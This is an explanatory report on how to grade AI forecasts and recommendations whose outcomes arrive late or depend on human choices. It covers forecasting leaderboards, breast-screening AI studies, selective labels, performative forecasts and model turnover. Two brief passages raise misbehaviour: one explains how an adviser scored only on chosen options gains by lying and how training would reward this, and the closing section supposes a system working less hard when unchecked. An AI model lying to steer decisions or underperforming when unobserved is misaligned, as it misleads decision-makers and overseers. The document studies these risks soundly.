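The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions." *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) treats conditional forecasts and forecasts of AI progress as still unproven. "Equal" is a fair guess from the 2026 results, but there is much less support for "beat", since the Pros finished slightly ahead in both FutureEval rounds and the institute itself claims only parity.

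Besides ForecastBench, Alexander cites the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete on one leaderboard. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, and that this changed his mind about AI forecasting. He works with Preseen, a company that enters such bots. But a top place on a crowded leaderboard tends to overstate a forecaster's skill, because luck also helps determine who gets there.

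### Many entrants, lucky winners

With enough entrants, somebody will do very well by chance. The average scores of the top ten bots in the spring tournament had intervals about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good and their luck independent, the winner would still have finished about six points above average.

The actual winner, GreeneiBot2, finished 18.9 points above average, so it clearly had skill. But the top ten bots' averages ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a spread that luck alone could produce, and Metaculus couldn't separate any of them with confidence. Luck can also distort an average based on few questions, so Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead. One bot's average would have placed it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

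The best way to check whether a top-scoring bot was lucky is to score it on new questions. Only six of the ten bots that qualified for the spring team were also among the ten highest-scoring bots on the 99 shared questions. One of the other four, laertes, was leading the summer Metaculus Cup in August. Its developer may have improved it in the meantime, or it may have been unlucky in spring or lucky in summer, and we can't tell which from one more leaderboard. Registry operators who want to name their best system should choose the candidates using one set of resolved entries and publish their scores on another, as Metaculus did with its team.

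## Following patients for years to grade medical AI

The outcome of a medical prediction is harder to look up than that of a tournament question. It usually appears in one patient's records, perhaps years later, and only if somebody is still following that patient. Breast-cancer screening is a well-studied example. Suppose an AI system gives a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) a high risk score and marks a suspicious spot, but two radiologists see nothing wrong in the image and send the woman home. Nobody can tell that day whether the AI raised a false alarm or detected a cancer early.

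### Alarms that came years before the cancer

Norway is a good place to look for early alarms because its Cancer Registry also runs the national screening program, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models, a commercial product and one from the Norwegian Computing Center, on mammograms that one hospital took between 2008 and 2018.

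The data included 281 women whose cancer was found at a screening and who had also attended the two previous rounds, about two and four years earlier. The commercial model put 43 of them in the top 10% of risk scores at both earlier rounds. The researchers compared the model's marks with the place where the tumor later appeared, because a high score alone doesn't show that the model had detected the cancer. The marks were in the right place for 26 of the 43 women four years before diagnosis, 35 two years before, and 42 at diagnosis.

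Two experienced radiologists then looked back at the 26 correctly marked examinations from four years before, knowing where the cancer would appear. They saw nothing in 13 of them, and in another 10 they saw only non-specific signs that would probably not have justified calling the woman back for more tests. Two examinations showed subtle but significant signs, and only one had an obvious sign that the original readers had missed. The results for the other model were similar. A panel of experts grading these alarms at the time of the examinations would have rejected nearly all of them.

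For the other 17 women, the commercial model marked the wrong place four years before diagnosis. A registry that graded only whether a high score preceded a cancer would count these as successes, so its resolution rule should require the right location as well as a time limit. Even a correct mark doesn't prove that a tumor was already there. Some of the later cancers showed up two or four years earlier only as calcifications, specks of calcium that are usually harmless, so the model may sometimes have marked a place where a cancer was going to develop.

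### Alarms that no cancer followed

In a companion study from May, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) searched the same hospital's data for the opposite cases: mammograms that both models had placed in the top 5% and both original radiologists had judged normal, with no cancer diagnosed in the next six years. They found 252 and reviewed a random 120.

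About 70% of each model's marks were on calcifications with no other suspicious sign. The reviewing radiologists judged 76% of the mammograms negative and nearly all the rest probably benign. They judged 93% negative when they had an earlier mammogram for comparison, but only 58% when they didn't. The AI models could not make such comparisons.

These reviewers knew that none of the women had been diagnosed with cancer, which may have made the marks seem more harmless. In the June study, the reviewers knew where tumors had later appeared, which should have made them more likely to see signs of cancer. They still saw very little, which makes that result more convincing.

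### How often a rejected alarm comes true

We can't learn from either study how likely a rejected alarm is to be right. Every alarm in the June study came before a cancer because all the women in it had cancer, while every alarm in the May study's main group counts as false because the study selected alarms that no diagnosis followed. A reader of only one study could easily conclude that radiologists should always trust these alarms, or always ignore them. Together, the studies show that both correct and false alarms exist and what each kind tends to look like, but to find the proportion that are right, researchers need to follow all the alarms, whether or not the women are later diagnosed with cancer.

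A Swedish study by Sarah Hickman and colleagues shows how much the choice of women matters. According to RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*, the researchers ran three commercial systems on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 women. When the systems were set to a specificity of 90%, so that they wrongly flagged 10% of cancer-free cases, the best results were 19.7% of cancers flagged six years before diagnosis and 39.3% two years before. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, gives a range of 12.7% to 17% for ten years before. Flagging 10% of women at random would catch about 10% of cancers, so the best six-year result is about twice as good as chance and the ten-year results are only a little better than chance.

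Suppose that 1% of women will be diagnosed with cancer about six years after a mammogram. Out of 10,000 women, the best system would flag about 20 of the 100 who will be diagnosed and 990 of the 9,900 others, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct. But the researchers used a dataset with extra cancer cases, so about 38.5% of the women in the Swedish data had cancer. In such a group, 55% of the same system's alarms would be correct. The researchers also did not check whether high scores matched the location of the tumor.

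*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives more realistic figures, from 1,017,208 examinations in ordinary Norwegian screening. Screening found cancer in 4,871 of the about 30,500 examinations with the top 3% of AI scores. Another 344 were followed by an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a screening that found none and before the next scheduled one. Both radiologists had scored 226 of those 344 as negative.

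Of the roughly 25,600 alarms that screening did not confirm, 344 (1.3%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within two years. That is more than seven times the rate for all examinations in which screening found no cancer. The share of alarms that were early rather than false is probably higher, since this count leaves out cancers found at the next screening or later.

### When follow-up stops too soon

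Statisticians call an outcome censored when follow-up ends before it has had time to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on past mammograms from 115,973 British women, whose records were followed for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The system had flagged about a quarter of the 336 interval cancers and a quarter of the 789 cancers found at the next round. Had follow-up ended with the original screening, these cancers would have been censored, and about 280 early alarms would have counted as false. Only a little over half of those alarms marked the cancer's precise location.

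Censoring also distorts success rates when some patients leave early. Suppose a model raises alarms for 1,000 women, and 20 are diagnosed with cancer within two years. Another 480 then move away, and 15 of the remaining 500 are diagnosed in the following two years. Dividing 35 cancers by 1,000 women gives 3.5%, but this treats everyone who moved as healthy. A better method works out the chance of remaining cancer-free in each period, using only the women still being followed, and multiplies the results:

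1 − (980/1,000) × (485/500) = 4.9%.

This assumes that the women who moved away had the same risk as those who stayed. Without that assumption, a registry could give only a lower and an upper bound, as for other pending entries. Here the bounds would be 3.5% and 51.5%.

### When only some patients get a proper test

Verification bias arises when the decision to give a patient a definitive test depends on the result being graded, or on the result of a method it is being compared with. In breast screening, women usually have further scans or a biopsy only if radiologists recall them. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists don't recall, she usually won't have these tests, and it is easy to count the AI's alarm as false.

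In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer. Radiologists recall 70 of the 100, and tests confirm cancer in all 70. An AI system flags 60 of those 70 women and 15 of the 30 the radiologists missed.

| | Share found, counting only confirmed cancers | Share found, counting all cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 70 of 70 (100%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| AI system | 60 of 70 (86%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

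The AI system is better than the radiologists but looks worse, and its 15 most valuable alarms appear in the record as mistakes.

Real figures can shift even more. Google's system found 91.3% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those that the original screening had detected. When they added interval and next-round cancers, the figure fell to 54.1%. The first human reader found 43.7% on that longer count, less than the system. Some of the added cancers may not have existed at the time of the mammogram, so neither figure is exactly the share of existing tumors that the system found.

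Follow-up reduces verification bias but doesn't remove it. In the May study, "no cancer" meant that two later screening rounds were negative and no cancer was diagnosed between them. Radiologists read those later mammograms too, so they could have missed a slow-growing tumor every time. Tests after a recall aren't always conclusive either. Hovda and colleagues found 21 interval cancers among the top 1% of AI scores in women who had been recalled, tested and cleared.

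### Giving rejected alarms a proper test

A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI tested such alarms. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that an AI tool scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal screening results and classified 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them an MRI scan, which is more sensitive than a mammogram, while the others continued with ordinary screening.

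The researchers then followed both groups for 27 months and counted delayed detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumors larger than 15 millimeters, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports rates of 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were about the same size, fewer than 20 women without the extra MRI and about three with it had delayed detections, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Among the women the tool had classified as low-risk, who were not part of the randomized comparison, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000. The tool had therefore identified women at higher risk of a delayed detection, even though radiologists had called all the mammograms normal.

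MRI scans of women selected by this tool found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, according to Hall's June article, compared with 26 delayed detections per 1,000 among women without MRI. Part of the gap must come from cancers that the next mammogram would have caught while they were still small. Some of the extra cancers may also never have caused trouble.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have become apparent in the patient's lifetime without screening. A registry would count the AI's alarm as correct because a biopsy would confirm the cancer, even though the patient gained nothing and may have had unnecessary treatment. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, and researchers can only estimate how many were by comparing groups. ESMO's *AI based score as a selection tool for supplemental MRI* notes that most of the extra cancers in the trial's first results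 were invasive and several had more than one site. This suggests that finding them was useful, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

### Recording alarms without showing them

Apart from ScreenTrustMRI, all these results come from running AI on archived mammograms. Such retrospective studies are quick because the outcomes are already known, but a developer can adjust a threshold after seeing the results, and old images may not resemble new ones. A silent trial avoids both problems. The AI system reads new patients' images as they arrive, and the researchers record its output without using it in the patients' care. The recorded output is close to a registry entry if the researchers also fix the grading rule in advance.

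Kelly and colleagues ran a silent trial of Google's system at 12 screening sites in London, with 9,266 cases. At first, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they recalled 5.3%. The team had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016, and the newer ones were different. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A registry should treat such a change as a new version, because the same image can now get a different result.

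The London results cover only cancers found soon after the screening, so if the AI flagged a cancer that was found later, that still counts as a false alarm. The researchers could grade the stored outputs again after the next round of screening, as CAFA did with its old protein predictions.

### What MASAI's two-year wait showed

A silent trial can show whether an AI's alarms prove correct, but not whether showing them to radiologists helps patients. The largest completed test of that question is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious spots for them.

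The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are often aggressive. The first women joined in April 2021. All participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

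That is 12% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The university still used "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it met that standard. This result is useful because the AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The AI group also had better sensitivity, which here means the share of known cancers that screening found (80.5%, against 73.8%). This is harder to interpret than it looks. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The sensitivity in the AI group is therefore

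6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

This figure would be the same if all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 were overdiagnosed. The panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms could also be small and confined to the breast. Interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, about 15% of the extra detections. The other 85% might have been found at later screenings or not at all.

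More follow-up could help separate these possibilities. If AI found the extra cancers early, the other group's total should gradually catch up as its cancers surface, while overdiagnosis would leave a lasting gap. But many Swedish regions have already started introducing AI-supported screening, and once AI reads the mammograms of women in both groups, comparing the groups will be much less informative.

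Software also changes faster than patients' outcomes arrive. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but the two did about equally well on interval cancers. MASAI's results may therefore be a fair guide to the newer version's effect on interval cancers, but they are a less reliable guide to how many cancers screening would detect.

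An even larger trial started in England in November. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At that size, a comparison like MASAI's would have a margin of error about 2.6 times smaller, which is just about small enough to distinguish a 12% reduction in interval cancers from none.

### A registry that runs during ordinary care

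Hospitals keep using the software after trials end. The American College of Radiology runs *Assess-AI*, which it describes as a quality registry that continuously monitors clinical AI in practice. Such monitoring should catch sudden changes like the one in London, where the alarm rate alone showed that something was wrong.

Finding early alarms is harder because it requires outcomes from later years. If a registry compares AI output only with the radiologist's report, it will record every rejected alarm as a disagreement, without showing which ones were early. It would need to keep each alarm's date, location and software version, then check the patient's name against cancer records several years later. Norway can do this fairly easily because it has a national cancer registry, but it is harder in a country where patients move between hospitals and insurers that don't share records.

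### Leaving an alarm pending while a patient waits

Withholding a pending alarm from a patient's doctor might hurt the patient, even though recording it in a database doesn't. In a silent trial, some women may go home with a cancer that the software has already marked.

The usual defense is that nobody knows at the start whether the alarms are worth acting on, and that acting on them does harm. Women recalled unnecessarily suffer anxiety and sometimes have a biopsy, and overdiagnosed women may have treatment they never needed. In the Norwegian data, the top 3% included about 75 unconfirmed alarms for every interval cancer in the next two years. Recalling all those women would also take radiologists away from other patients.

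This defense gets weaker as evidence accumulates. In ScreenTrustMRI, offering an MRI prevented about one delayed detection for every 47 high-risk women. It would now be hard to justify another silent trial that hid this tool's alarms from doctors who had MRI scanners. It is less clear whether every hospital should start offering the scans. Gudmundsson reports that the tool isn't approved for clinical use and that nobody yet knows whether the earlier detections save lives or are worth the cost.

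Doctors can also respond to an alarm without ordering a scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial in which radiologists met to discuss any mammogram with an AI score above a preset level, even if neither original reader had selected it. Hovda and colleagues estimate that doing this for the top 1% of scores would raise the share of examinations discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%. That is about 4,000 extra discussions among a million examinations, 96 of them about women who went on to have interval cancers.

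The radiologists might still send many of those women home. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. The AI had marked 16 in the right place, but in retrospect radiologists thought only 10 of those had signs clear enough for a reasonable chance of detection. A second look at the same image probably wouldn't have helped the other six women, though a different kind of scan might have.

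The acceptable wait depends on how quickly the patient could be harmed. A possible early breast cancer usually leaves time for another look, but a possible bleed in the brain needs immediate attention. Before a silent trial begins, its organizers should decide which alarms a doctor will see immediately and when they will check whether the trial is still safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a check of this kind in MASAI, an analysis of the first 80,033 participants that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the same rate of false positives. If the AI had been causing radiologists to miss many cancers, this analysis would probably have shown it years before the interval-cancer results.

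Showing an alarm to a doctor makes the alarm harder to grade, because treatment can prevent the outcome that the model predicted. This is a drawback for the registry, but it isn't a good reason to hide a warning that doctors already know to be useful.

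## Recommendations whose results depend on whether they are followed

Recommendations are usually harder to grade than predictions, because people see only the result of the course they took. If an AI system advises a bank to lend to someone and the bank refuses, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Juniper's forecast about the asthma drug is easier to grade because, if the trial goes ahead, its result won't depend on whether anyone believed the forecast.

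### Outcomes that depend on somebody's decision

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applications that its loan officers had approved. D'Amour could check an AI system's prediction that an approved borrower would default, but had no outcome to check when the system favored an applicant the officers had rejected. The data could therefore show whether the system was good at spotting bad loans, but not whether it could safely expand lending.

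*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem that arises when recorded outcomes depend on choices people have already made, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Verification bias in breast screening is a medical form of the same problem.

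Judges may also notice things that no database records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If these affect both the judge's decision and the outcome, evaluations that ignore them are misleading, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten an algorithm rates riskiest, and compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80. They know all these outcomes because a judge released everyone in both groups. But contraction can't test the algorithm on the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and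 colleagues also used differences between judges in their 2018 study of bail.

### Weighting each case

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment for 200 patients, of whom 100 are easy cases and 100 are hard. Doctors follow the advice in 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, and otherwise choose a treatment themselves.

| Successful treatments | Doctors followed the advice | Doctors did something else |
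|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard cases | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| All cases | 82 of 100 (82%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |

The 82% is too high, because easy cases make up four-fifths of the followed cases but only half of all cases. If doctors had followed the advice every time, we would expect 90 successes among the easy cases and 50 among the hard ones, or 70% overall.

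Inverse weighting recovers this figure from the followed cases alone. Each one counts as 1 divided by the chance that doctors would follow the advice in a case of that kind. An easy case counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 cases and a hard one as 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimated success rate is

(72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 200 = 70%.

In effect, each hard case in which doctors followed the advice also represents four in which they didn't.

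The same method gives 75% for the doctors' own choices. The advice was 5 percentage points worse than those choices, although it seemed 19 points better. A registry that recorded only the success rate of followed advice would not have shown that the advice was worse.

One of the method's strong assumptions is that, among cases of the same recorded kind, whether doctors follow the advice is unrelated to how well it would have worked. Suppose they followed it in hard cases only when the patient looked unusually strong, and it would have succeeded in just 20% of the other 80 hard cases. The true average would be 58%, but the weighted estimate would still be 70%.

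Weighting also assumes that every case had some chance of being in the followed group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because experts reject some kinds of case every time. If doctors never followed the advice in hard cases, the weight for those cases would be 1/0. With no data on how often the advice succeeds in them, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Following the advice in one hard case out of 100 would hardly help, because that case would have a weight of 100. The estimate would be 45% if it failed and 95% if it succeeded.

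*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes both assumptions to get a single estimate, and gives only partial answers when decision-makers use information missing from the record. D'Amour also mentions the requirement that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. This would fail if treating one patient used up the last hospital bed.

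A registry of recommendations can support weighting only if it records whether people followed each recommendation, what they did instead if they didn't, and as much as possible of what they knew when they decided.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can influence events even if it contains no advice. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behavior and so invalidate itself. Machine learning researchers now study such forecasts as "performative prediction", using a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

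Economists in the 1950s, including Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a traffic jam, so that the chance of a jam is 90% minus half of the published forecast. If the app publishes 90%, the chance drops to 45% and the forecast is badly wrong. If it publishes 60%, the chance is 90% − 30% = 60%, and the forecast is right. An accurate forecast exists in any case like this, as long as small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

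According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), it is always possible to efficiently find calibrated forecasts that influence their own outcomes, but these forecasts aren't always desirable. For example, suppose a forecast of a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, so the chance really is 5%, while a forecast of 95% starts a run on the bank and makes the chance 95%. Both forecasts are calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so a registry couldn't distinguish them by score, even though the second helps to ruin the bank.

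A forecast can also prevent its own test. If Juniper had given the asthma drug a 10% chance and the sponsor had canceled the trial as a result, the entry would have been void, even if the drug would have worked.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event *Y* if *X* happens, written P(*Y* | *X*), while a causal forecast gives the probability of *Y* if somebody makes *X* happen, written P(*Y* | do(*X*)). Alexander illustrates the difference with a US election. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but perhaps only because an economy that is already bad helps them win. Someone deciding how to vote needs the causal forecast.

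FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* has a more extreme example. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. The model's answer was about 62% if US lawmakers paused frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if they didn't. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, explaining that lawmakers were unlikely to pass one so soon without some great shock, which would also make the damage likely. On that explanation, the gap between the two forecasts is not a strong argument against a pause.

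This explanation is enough to produce such a gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening. Lawmakers pass a pause 50% of the time after a shock and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The damage has a 90% chance after a shock and a 7% chance otherwise, with or without a pause. The probability of the damage is then about 63% given a pause and 8% given no pause, even though the pause has no effect.

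A registry can grade a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so the 62% forecast has about a 98.5% chance of never being graded. Even if a pause happened, the result would test what the model expects in worlds with a pause, not what it thinks a pause would cause.

FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, and to restrict such forecasts to cases where one well-informed person will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. This seems sensible for a charity deciding on a grant. But the track record FutureSearch cites is for its underlying forecaster, and the company reports no test of the causal forecasts against outcomes. Alexander reports another idea, which is to ask an AI for forecasts under every combination of relevant conditions and compare those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give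 1,024 combinations, which an AI can manage, but the comparison will still mislead if an important condition is missing.

Earlier AI systems had trouble even with ordinary conditional forecasts. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November article and found they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on traditional ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

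### Replaying a game to see the other course

The institute has since built a test in which researchers can observe what would have happened under a different choice. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described the first version in June. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen later. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing, and let the game continue.

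The researchers tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. On average, all nine models forecast the altered games more accurately when told about the change. The researchers call this a demonstration, and the forecasts still had plenty of room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.165 when the stated condition changed nothing but 0.360 when the change of government was real.

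The version of *ForecastBench-Sim* that Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published in November also removes most of the luck from grading by continuing each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same turn. If a model gives an event a 40% chance and it happens in 700 of the 1,000 continuations, the forecast was 30 percentage points too low, an error that can't be measured from a single real event.

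In this version the Freeciv questions are conditional rather than causal. Each of 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the game's future, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction (86% to 94% of the time), but often by the wrong amount. On average the second forecasts were no better than the first. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact and used averages from other games. The models' average error score was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for the baseline. A forecaster that knew the true starting probability but ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, so a large part of the models' error came from difficulty forecasting the game even without the new fact.

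Models did better on causal questions in an epidemic simulator, where they forecast new infections after 25%, 50% or 90% of a simulated population received a vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. This was probably an easier test, since the question included the vaccine's effectiveness and the effect of vaccination is well understood. In simulations without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from textbook equations.

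These results may understate what current systems can do, because the researchers asked for the lowest available reasoning setting. It is also unclear how well the results apply to real decisions. Alexander defends the use of Freeciv by arguing that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That is plausible, but the game's civilizations follow fixed rules, while people react to each other's decisions less predictably.

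### Letting chance decide

A hospital cannot see how the same patient would have done under a different treatment, but it can choose at random whether to follow the AI's recommendation in some cases. Random choice makes the patients whose recommendations were followed similar on average to those whose recommendations were not, even in ways nobody recorded. It also gives each recommendation in the experiment a known probability of being followed.

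Randomizing only a small share of decisions limits the harm but also yields less evidence. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 decisions a year between two accepted treatments and chooses at random in 4% of them, so that about 200 patients get the treatment an AI recommends and 200 get the other. If success rates are around 70%, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' rates would be about 9 percentage points after a year. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,250 patients in each group, or more than six years at this rate.

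Randomizing the decision is sometimes unacceptable. A court can't choose at random whom to jail, and a doctor shouldn't withhold a treatment already known to save lives. Randomizing is easier to defend when competent people would disagree about the choice and a mistake would be small or reversible. That excludes cases in which experts all reject the AI's advice, and inverse weighting fails in those cases too. If a registry can't test such advice safely, it should report bounds on the advice's success rate.

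A milder option is to randomize whether the decision-maker sees the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024), with a formula that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge made every decision but saw the recommendation in only a random half of cases. The judge decided differently from the formula in 24% of the 948 cases where the recommendation was shown and 30% of the 943 where it was not.

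This design can show whether advice reduces errors even though nobody knows how many errors there are. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well if released without a deposit. A judge working alone releases 60, of whom 50 behave and 10 don't. The errors are those 10, plus the *N* − 50 people who had to post bail unnecessarily. A judge with the advice releases 64, of whom 56 behave and 8 don't, so the errors are 8 + (*N* − 56). *N* cancels when we subtract one total from the other, which leaves 8 fewer errors with the advice.

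In Dane County, seeing the recommendation made no difference to the judge's error rate. But the recommendation changed only about one decision in 18, so even excellent advice could not have helped much. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated bounds on how well the formula would have done by itself. The outcome was uncertain only where the judge required bail and the formula would not have, which was less than 10% of cases. The bounds were therefore narrow enough to show that the formula would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

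Making decisions partly by chance can also help keep advisers honest. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't ensure truthful advice when only the chosen option's outcome can be scored. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast, and an expert knows that the first has a 50% chance of success and the second 10%. If the expert forecasts honestly, the company launches the first, and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the expert lies and gives the first product 5%, the company launches the second, and the expected score improves to 0.09 (lower is better). Training an AI adviser on scores like these would reward such lies.

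The standard solution gives every option some chance of selection and divides the score by that chance, which is inverse weighting again. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that the company must then sometimes launch the product it expects to do worse. If this is made rare, the experts' rewards vary widely. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring experts on their predictions of a separate piece of evidence, such as the company's private information about a product, so that the company can always pick the best option. The method worked in simulations, but it requires evidence that is independent of the experts' evidence and related to the real outcome.

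### One result and many steps

Even when people follow a recommendation and the outcome is clear, the recommendation may have been one of many steps that led to that outcome. Working out how much each step contributed is known as the credit assignment problem.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some expert commentators took it for a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game after 211 moves, and move 37 became a famous example of a machine finding a good move that experts had missed.

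AlphaGo's win is very weak evidence that move 37 helped it. AlphaGo made 105 other moves in the game, and Lee's moves mattered too. If move 37 had raised AlphaGo's chance of winning from 60% to 62%, a win would have been only 1.03 times as likely with the move as without it. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need to play about 9,300 games from the position after move 37 and another 9,300 from the position after an ordinary alternative. The result would also depend on who played those games, since a weaker player might not know how to follow up a brilliant move.

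Most advice concerns situations that can't be replayed, but a registry can collect smaller predictions at each step. For example, an AI system that recommends a new blood-pressure drug could also predict the patient's blood pressure in two weeks. The registry could grade that prediction long before anyone knew whether the patient had avoided a stroke. However, a correct prediction wouldn't show that the old drug would have done worse.

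## What a track record says about entries still pending

By 2028, Juniper 2.1 might have a good score on 200 resolved forecasts, with another 300 pending. Bounds on the success rate won't much help someone who has to act on a pending forecast, because the bounds are wide when so many results are missing. That person will probably reason, like Goldman's layperson choosing between experts, that Juniper has been accurate so far and so deserves trust this time.

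This argument makes three assumptions that a list of past scores can't test: that the system giving the advice is the same one that produced the record, that the resolved questions resemble the pending one, and that the system works equally hard whether or not anyone can check the result.

### Models that change before the results arrive

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), published in September, tested 15 models. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose price list dates from late October, tested 12. Only Claude Opus 5 appears in both. The later study used newer versions of at least four of the earlier study's other models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5. The studies had different purposes, so model turnover doesn't explain all of the difference between their selections. But at this pace, developers will replace most models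 long before a two-year forecast resolves.

Juniper 2.1's record is still the right one for judging the pending forecasts it made, even if nobody can run it any more. The current version is harder to judge. Suppose each version lasts four months, and that equal numbers of its forecasts take one month, six months and two years to resolve. When the next version arrives, only a quarter of the old one's forecasts have resolved, all of them one-month forecasts. Nobody who used that version while it was current could have seen a record of its longer forecasts.

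People will therefore fall back on the previous version's record, though how far it applies to the new version is uncertain. When Tu and colleagues ran one model, GPT-6 Astra, at two levels of reasoning effort, its scores on individual tasks correlated at 0.56, compared with a median of 0.26 for other pairs of systems. A retrained successor may well differ more from its predecessor than a single model does between effort levels.

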